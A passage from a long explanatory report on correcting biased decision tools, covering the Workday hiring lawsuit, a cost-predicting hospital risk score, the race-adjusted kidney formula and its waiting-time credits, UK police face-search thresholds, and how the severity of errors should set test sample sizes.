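No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far mostly concern which claims may go forward, but they suggest how a vendor could be liable. Lin has allowed the federal claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent when it screens applicants. She also held that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, whether or not the employer is liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, people who live and apply for jobs in other states can use that law too.

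A hearing on whether the plaintiffs can sue as groups is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 people in the age collective would have to pursue their claims separately. Few could afford to, and each would still need data on thousands of other applicants to show a disparity. If the plaintiffs win, the court could examine a tool's effects across many employers at once. But a combined figure could hide or exaggerate the disparity at any one employer, as it could in the pymetrics audits.

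Bana told Dunham that employers, rather than vendors, currently face the legal risk. But usually only the vendor can retrain the model or see how the tool performs at other companies. Making vendors liable as well would give them a stronger reason to fix their models.

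## Health care: changing what a risk score predicts

Hospitals treat patients whether or not a risk score selects them for extra help, so their records show how ill those patients turned out to be. Nobody could check pymetrics' models in this way, because the rejected applicants never did the job. In 2019 researchers used hospital records to test a commercial risk score. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the score predicted each patient's cost, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers proposed changing what the score predicted.

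### How the score selected patients

US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a leading product without naming it. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and reported that health systems used the product for 100 million people.

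The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

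Cost was a reasonable target. The programmes aim partly to save money, sick people usually cost more to treat, and every insurance claim records a cost. Cost was also the industry's usual target. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Two equally ill patients

Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Patient A lives near a clinic and can take paid time off for appointments. Patient B has the same insurance but lives far from a clinic and loses wages for every visit, so B puts off care until an emergency.

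| Last year | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Doctor's appointments | $1,800 | $400 |
| Specialists | $2,700 | $0 |
| Medicines | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Emergency care | $0 | $1,900 |
| Total cost | $7,500 | $3,500 |

If nothing changes, an accurate cost score will predict $7,500 for A and $3,500 for B. A programme with a cut-off of $6,000 will enrol A and leave out B. It will also enrol a third patient who has only one condition but costs $6,500. At the end of the year B will have cost $3,500, as the score predicted, so a test of the score's accuracy will show no error.

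A score that predicted the number of chronic conditions would rank A and B equally, and both above the third patient. But it would depend on doctors having diagnosed those conditions. If nobody has tested B's kidneys, B's records show two conditions instead of three, and B still ranks below A. So a count of diagnoses is also a proxy for illness, though a closer one than cost.

The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines it by revisiting the care-management score. In the example, last year's spending helps predict next year's, but when two patients have the same conditions, the difference in their past spending mainly reflects who had better access to care. A cost score that used only diagnoses would give patients A and B the same prediction.

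### Illness at equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the score's inputs, its predictions and what happened to the patients afterwards, which outside researchers rarely obtain for a commercial product.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The difference in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30% difference in death rates, according to earlier research.

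The score was nevertheless accurate about money. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. In symbols, where R is the score, C is cost, H is the number of active conditions and E is the average:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

The score was thus roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had lower costs for specialists and hospital surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain these differences. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They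 cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

Comparing selection rates would have wrongly suggested a bias against white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those whom the hospital automatically identified for the programme, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. The white selection rate was only about 63% of the Black rate, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, so a fair score would have selected them even more often.

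The researchers simulated how many more Black patients the programme would identify without this gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure shows the size of the gap, but it isn't a forecast of what a better score would achieve. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a score is calculated. It also swapped patients only in one direction, so sicker white patients below the cut-off did not gain places.

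### What happens when the target changes

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

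| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Compared with the patients selected by the original score, this group accounted for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital that cared only about saving money would have reason to predict avoidable cost, which alone would raise the share of Black patients by half. Saving money and treating Black patients fairly therefore conflict much less than the original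 score made it seem.

Human review reduced the bias much less than a new prediction target did. After doctors decided whom to enrol, 19.2% of the patients in the programme were Black. If they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups, it would have been 26.9%. Doctors saw extra information about each patient, but they largely reproduced the pattern in the scores.

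### What the 84% measures

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company next tried a new target, an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

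The widely quoted "84% reduction in bias" therefore refers to a reduction in how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score. It doesn't mean that 84% more Black patients received help, or that Black patients became healthier. The figure came from an experiment on existing data, not from observing patients' care. It may also overstate the new index's improvement. If the health part of the index predicted chronic conditions, it was tested on nearly the same thing it was designed to predict. Laboratory results, which the researchers had used to check the original score, would have been a more independent test.

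Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias, because changing the target removed most of the gap while the inputs and the training process stayed the same. More records of Black patients' costs would only have shown the same underspending.

### How regulators and the company responded

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth to investigate and to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate by race, or else stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The disparate-impact theory in employment law uses the same reasoning.

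In December 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and the five leading health insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms (Park (2019), in *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*). Some of these insurers had not made the score, but it was sensible to ask them too because predicting cost was common across the industry.

UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The best argument for it is that it predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an insurer could reasonably use it to plan a budget, but this doesn't justify using it to decide who needs a nurse. A vendor can sell the same score for both purposes, and a hospital may not realise that "high risk" means a high risk of high costs.

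The company deserves credit for repeating the study on its own data and testing a repair. When the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better predictor, which they hoped to include in a future version. But a successful experiment helps patients only if the company releases the new score, hospitals adopt it and the additional patients benefit from the programme. Measuring that benefit would require comparing enrolment, emergency visits and health before and after hospitals made the change.

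### The kidney formula and the waiting list

A new risk score changes future selections, but a correction to the US kidney transplant system also provided a remedy for people whom an older formula had disadvantaged. That formula was a short equation rather than a machine-learning product. It estimated kidney function from a person's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove.

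In 1999, researchers modified the kidney test's equation to adjust Black patients' results, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. The researchers relied on studies that included few Black people and on a false theory about differences in creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The risk score ignored race and was still biased, so whether a formula uses race is a poor guide to whether it is fair.

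The adjustment mattered because patients who are not yet on dialysis start gaining waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20 or below, and people who have waited longer get higher priority. If the adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate by 16%, the unadjusted figure would have to fall to about 17.2 before the adjusted one reached 20. If the unadjusted figure fell by two points a year, the patient would start gaining waiting time nearly 17 months later than without the adjustment.

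The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, banned race-based versions of the formula from 27 July 2022. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not apply to people already on the list. They would have kept the late starting dates the old formula had given them.

From 5 January 2023, a second policy required every kidney transplant programme to look for Black patients on its list who should have qualified sooner, and to apply for waiting-time credit on their behalf (UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). The programme had to document a date on which the patient's estimated kidney function was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then ran from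 that date (slides from SRTR, a registry of transplant patients).

### What the credits achieved

By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credits totaling 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay. A typical wait for a kidney is three to five years, so a 1.7-year credit can greatly improve someone's place in the queue.

Of those who received credits, 7,484 had a transplant during the study period. Many would have had one anyway, so this number overstates the policy's effect. Khazanchi and colleagues measured the effect better by comparing transplant rates before and after the policy. Their study, described in Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, used data on all US kidney transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the policy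 change, then levelled off.

ConsultantLive reports that Black candidates received more kidneys from dead donors after the policy, but that transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This suggests that the credits caused the rise, although something else could have caused it. Waiting time affects who gets a kidney from a dead donor, whereas a living donor usually chooses the recipient.

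Kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves others down. The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly, which an accompanying commentary described as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Other candidates outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so even if they had lost every extra kidney that Black candidates received, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. The total number of transplants was also growing, which could have hidden a small loss. But other candidates had held their places partly because the old formula delayed Black candidates, so a small loss would not make the correction unfair.

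### People the credits missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, which surprised Khazanchi. Some may not have qualified because doctors discovered their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others may have qualified but been listed at hospitals with too few staff to search for old test results, which were often held by other health systems. Programmes had until January 2024 to finish reviewing their lists, but six months into the policy only 12 of the 232 active programmes had confirmed that they had finished, according to an OPTN monitoring report.

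*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* shows that much depended on old records. One transplant centre identified 274 Black patients as eligible for credit.

| What happened to them | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Were no longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

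Almost as many patients missed out on credit for lack of records as received it. Those who received it gained between one month and 21 years. These figures come from one centre, which may not be typical, but any search of this kind will tend to miss people who rarely saw a doctor, because they have fewer old test results. The policy therefore partly repeated the problem with the cost score, which also underestimated the needs of people who had received little care.

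The credits also came too late for people who had died or become too ill for a transplant before the policy began. They could not help patients whose doctors, reassured by the old formula's results, had never referred them to a transplant centre.

The kidney system made it unusually easy to redress harm. Anyone could recalculate the formula, a single body controlled the waiting list, and the harm was lost time on it, which that body could restore. With a commercial risk score, a hospital would need the vendor to run the corrected model on old insurance claims. The hospital could then offer places to patients who should have qualified, but that would not undo a stroke or an emergency operation that earlier care might have prevented.

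## Police face searches: a higher threshold, adopted and reversed

In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold for a match in their face search software nationwide, then reversed the change the following month. A review had found that the software more often suggested the wrong person when police searched for women, Black people or people aged 40 and under. The higher threshold greatly reduced this bias, but it also cut the number of leads, and police forces complained. The public learned of the bias in December 2025, and replacement software will not reach forces until at least 2027.

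### How a search works, and who a false match harms

The Police National Database pools intelligence from every police force in the UK. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police search its roughly 19 million custody images (photographs of people detained at police stations) about 25,000 times a month. They usually start with a picture of an unknown suspect from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media post. Software from the German company Cognitec scores each custody image for similarity to that picture and lists the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

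A false positive harms someone in the database, who may come under suspicion for a crime they had nothing to do with. It does little harm to the person in the suspect's picture, because the police were already looking for them. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of people whom police never charged. Police have also illegally kept images they should have deleted. Computer Weekly cites a review that put the number of these images in the hundreds of thousands, while Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, estimated in 2023 that there were "probably several million". Deleting them would protect the people in them from false matches, however biased the software was.

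### The laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the database uses. The Home Office commissioned the work from the laboratory (NPL), which is Britain's national measurement institute. The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. NPL searched for them among about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, about 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

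In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photo was in the database, and the software ranked it first in all but three. But if police set no threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong people. NPL therefore ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database. At five thresholds, it measured how often the software missed someone who was in the database and how often it returned a match for someone who wasn't.

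| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| White people | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| **True matches found** | | | | | |
| White people | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
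| Asian people | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black people | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the average for all Black people understates the rate for Black women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

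At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13% of true matches for Black people, compared with 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. Raising the threshold had replaced a disparity in false positives with one in missed matches. The group most affected also changed. The software now missed matches most often for Black men (17%), although the difference between them and Black women could just about be due to chance.

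This happens because the software's scores differ between groups in two ways, and no single threshold can correct both. The software gives pairs of photos of different Black women unusually high scores, so many of these pairs pass a low threshold. It also gives some pairs of photos of the same Black man unusually low scores, so a high threshold excludes them.

The two errors also harm different people. When the software misses a Black suspect, it harms victims rather than the suspect. If offenders and victims often belong to the same ethnic group, more crimes against Black people would go unsolved. This is a disadvantage of the higher threshold, but detectives can still solve a crime in other ways, and a missed match doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

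News outlets reported that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio comes from false positive rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, and the 0.1% is based on very few errors. At a threshold of 0.70, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio was only about five, but the difference was 57 percentage points instead of 10.

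### A difference too small to test

At 0.85 the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white people. NPL considered the differences between groups at this threshold too small to count as statistically significant. It counts a system as equitable if the groups' results do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people affected. The software could therefore pass at 0.85 under the second of these conditions.

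But a result that could be due to chance does not show that the groups are treated alike. Sixty Black women took part, with about ten photos each, so a rate of 1.2% means roughly seven false matches, perhaps all involving one or two women. A larger test might show whether the difference is real. Under NPL's second condition, a smaller test makes a system more likely to pass, which gives anyone who wants a good result a reason to recruit fewer people.

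There is also good reason to think the difference at 0.85 is real, because it continues the pattern at lower thresholds. Black women had the highest false positive rate at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 too, and the difference at 0.80 was significant.

Whether 1.2% matters in practice depends on the real database, which is about 100 times larger than the test database and has a different mix of people. If that mix matches recent arrest figures, about 1% of the images, or 190,000, show Black women, which is about six times as many as in the test. If Black women are falsely matched only with other Black women, the 1.2% rate would rise to about 7%. But the real database would also contain over 400 times as many images of white men as the test did, so a rate too low to see in the test could become substantial for them too. The test shows that the software treats groups differently, but not how large the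 gap is in practice.

### The effect of whom police search for

Even with fair software, some groups would face more false matches if police searched for people from those groups more often, because a false match is usually the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. NPL estimated who would appear as the top false match if the mix of suspects followed arrest figures for England and Wales.

| | Share of searches | Share of top false matches, no threshold | Share of top false matches, threshold 0.70 |
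|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

NPL concluded that the mix of suspects can matter more than bias in the algorithm. When it gave every group an equal share of searches, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70, compared with 9% with this mix of suspects. The software still has a large effect. Black women account for 1% of these searches and 9% of the false matches, while white men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the false matches. Part of this imbalance comes from the test database, in which only a sixth of the images showed white men.

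Correcting the software would therefore not equalise the risk. Black people make up about 4% of the combined Asian, Black and white population, but about 10% of arrests across those groups. They are more likely to be in the database, and police are probably more likely to search for someone who looks like them.

### From the warning to the reversal

Officials had signs of bias well before 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the database's search in 2022, a year after upgrading it. The upgrade had increased correct matches sevenfold, but the search produced more false positives for women than for men, and results varied by race. In the winter of 2023, the Home Office commissioned a more thorough test from NPL.

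Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy across forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to its own documents, this significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. It also reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the next month.

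In 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The public did not learn of the bias until 4 December 2025, more than a year after the warning, when the Home Office published NPL's results on the same day that it began a consultation on facial recognition law. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

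The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm in response to the findings and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It did not mention in its summary that police had already tried a more direct remedy, a higher threshold, and abandoned it. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the following week.

### Which threshold police use now

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but published figures suggest it is about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In NPL's test, the overall figure was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. At thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home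 Office says the bias occurs therefore appears to include ordinary police use.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's finding that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. This is far above the 14% at the higher threshold, and also above the earlier 56%. The figures may not be fully comparable, since some of the searches may have used other databases, but they give no indication that police have raised the threshold again.

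### The police defence and the critics' answer

The police argue that the higher threshold eliminated too many leads. A lead can help catch a violent offender, and officers are supposed to check it before they act, so a false match should only waste some staff time. The NPCC documents also state that by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the database.

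Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and pointed out that false matches waste police time too.

The fall from 56% to 14% in the share of searches returning a result doesn't show whether the lost leads were useful. In NPL's test, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of true matches. If the same were true in practice, at most about 15% of searches could have found the right person before the change. At least 41 of every 56 searches that returned a result would have offered only wrong people, and police would have lost little of value.

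The police could reply that real pictures are much worse than NPL's. The volunteers' photos were in focus and showed the whole face, whereas a security camera may capture a blurred, partial face. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a higher threshold would exclude many more true matches in practice than in the test. Custody images can also be poor. According to Biometric Update, a Scottish review found that a "sizeable portion" of those taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition.

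Both explanations probably account for part of the fall. The police could estimate how much each contributed by checking, for a few months of old searches, how many of the possible matches that passed each threshold were the right person. Without such figures, the forces' complaint shows that the higher threshold produced fewer names, but not that the police solved fewer crimes because of it.

The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety. People may not know that a face search led police to them, and a false match can do harm without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, took legal action against the Metropolitan Police after live cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. His case involved a different system, but a stop like his would not be included in a count of wrongful arrests.

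### What inspectors found about human review

Because the police had abandoned the higher threshold, protection against biased results depended on the officers who checked them. The Home Office asked the inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine this safeguard, and it reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the main findings. Some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took "inappropriate investigative action".

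Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which makes reliable matches less likely. They confirmed that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces were still holding custody images they should have deleted.

The Home Office says that investigators must "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry" before acting on a match. These findings show that some did not, but not how often review fails. Inspectors described the worst cases as few, and most officers may check matches properly. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, said that police remained committed to using it responsibly.

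This kind of review is also difficult because the software picks the faces most like the suspect's from 19 million images, and the operator has to reject those that belong to someone else. Many people are worse at telling apart faces of races they see less often, which could make review least reliable for the groups with the most false matches. NPL did not test the operators, so its results can't show how much of the bias operators remove.

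Even good review leaves some of the disparity. If operators rejected 90% of false matches in every group, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. Far fewer people would be wrongly suspected, but Black women would still face about 99 times the risk that white women do.

No one can check a review without records, and CaraComp reports that police do not always log their searches. Without a record, police also cannot find and inform people who were questioned because of a false match.

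### Why better software has not reached the police

All the forces search the same national system, so none of them can update it alone. The Home Office installed the current algorithm in 2021, and its public summary doesn't explain why the database was still running version 5.5 four years later. Any improvement Cognitec made in later versions could not reach the police until the Home Office installed it.

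An upgrade would also have meant choosing and testing a new threshold, which the Home Office may not have wanted to do for Cognitec software it was about to replace. But police could have kept the higher threshold on the existing software until the replacement was ready.

The replacement comes from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and a nearly identical database. Its report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), gives 3,981 as the lowest score for a true match and 3,051 as the highest for a false one. With a threshold between the two, Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any group.

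It also had much smaller gaps than Cognitec's when NPL set the threshold low enough to produce false positives.

| False positives | Everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, threshold 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

This is strong evidence that Idemia's algorithm is fairer, but police probably won't get perfect results. Among 19 million images, some strangers will probably look more alike than any in the test, and poor pictures will lower the scores of true matches. The scores of strangers and true matches could then overlap, and police would again have to choose between false matches and missed ones. If they chose a low threshold to get more leads, some of the disparity would return. At a threshold that gave false positives in 10% of searches overall,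 the rate was 15.6% for Black women and 7.8% for white people. At a very high threshold, the algorithm found 95% of true matches overall but missed 9.8% for Black women and 4.7% for Black men.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to come into operation during 2026. Eleven months later, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that the algorithm would be available for forces to roll out "from next year". The announcement calls the algorithm "without bias", but NPL's results support that only for a certain range of thresholds on one set of photos. The phrase "roll out" suggests that forces may adopt it at different times, so some people could remain exposed to the old software for longer than others.

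### Essex's pause and the planned law

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator had audited it. Live cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and officers can stop someone within moments of an alert, so they have less time to check for a false match than after a database search. Pausing is also easier for one force that uses cameras on particular days than for a national service that detectives use hundreds of times a day. Still, police chiefs had evidence of more than a potential risk in the national database, and they kept using it at the lower threshold.

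Parliament has never passed a comprehensive law on police facial recognition. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the minimum human rights protections they thought such a law should contain, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). On 4 November the government announced plans to require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and to write a legal code of practice for police. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that a single new oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing ones. In extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

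Compulsory testing would not by itself have prevented the 2024 reversal. The Home Office had commissioned an independent test that found the bias, and police chiefs knew the result when they chose the setting that gave them more leads. To prevent a repeat, the code would have to cover the threshold police use, who may change it, and the size of the gap allowed between groups. A duty to publish the threshold and the test results would let outsiders check. The government also promised to let police use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area, but this rule suits live cameras and would do little to limit database searches.

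William Webster, the UK government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable. In 2024 the police chiefs had made that judgement themselves, without telling the data protection regulator. He also asks whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

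## How the severity of a decision should set the standard of testing before release

When British police chiefs chose a threshold for face searches in 2024, they had a test that showed bias but no rule on how much bias to accept. A sensible limit depends on severity, meaning how much harm one wrong decision does, including how hard it is to reverse. Google could release a photo app, wait for complaints and then block a label. If a city did the same with a tool that picks people for fraud investigations, it would investigate many innocent people before anyone fixed the tool.

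### Harm before a fix

The harm a biased tool does to a group before it is fixed is roughly N × e × h × T, where N is the number of decisions the tool makes about the group each month, e is the excess error rate (the group's error rate minus that of the best-served group), h is the harm per error, and T is the number of months from release until a fix is in use. If a tool makes 10,000 decisions a month about a group, the excess error rate is 2 percentage points, and the fix takes 14 months, the group suffers 10,000 × 0.02 × 14 = 2,800 extra errors.

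If those errors are mislabelled photos, the company can correct nearly all of them at once. If they are wrongful fraud investigations, the city can pay any benefits it withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that followed. If redress reaches half of the people affected and covers half of each person's loss, it repairs a quarter of the harm and leaves the equivalent of 2,100 errors. The US kidney transplant network searched for the people its old formula had delayed, but it could do nothing for those who had already died.

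T is hard to predict because it includes both the time before anyone notices the bias and the time it takes to build and adopt a fix. IBM released a new gender classifier 66 days after the auditors privately notified it. Meta launched its new ad delivery system more than three years after the government's charge. British police will have waited more than two years for new face search software after learning that the old software was biased.

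A vendor that can't count on a quick fix has to reduce e before release, and it has to test the product to measure e. If an error does ten times as much harm in one use as in another, the vendor has to cut the number of extra errors tenfold to keep the total harm the same. Nobody can say how many offensive photo labels do as much harm as one wrongful arrest, so the formula works better for comparing broad classes of decision than for calculating an exact limit.

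### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of one group and 2% of another. A tester who checks 100 people from each group can expect one error in the first and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Statisticians plan a test by deciding how often they are willing to be wrong. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and n independent cases in each group, the measured gap varies by chance with a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to reach that mark, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and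 solving for n gives:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two groups' error rates are 1% and 2%, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300, cases per group. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the tester needs about 23,500. The ratio between the rates is the same, but errors are ten times rarer, so it takes about ten times as many cases to see the same number of errors.

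The table combines this calculation with the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a month for 14 months.

| Error rates to tell apart | Extra errors before the fix | Cases per group | Cases for 12 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 14,000 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,400 | 2,300 | 28,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 140 | 23,500 | 282,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 14 | 235,000 | 2.8 million |

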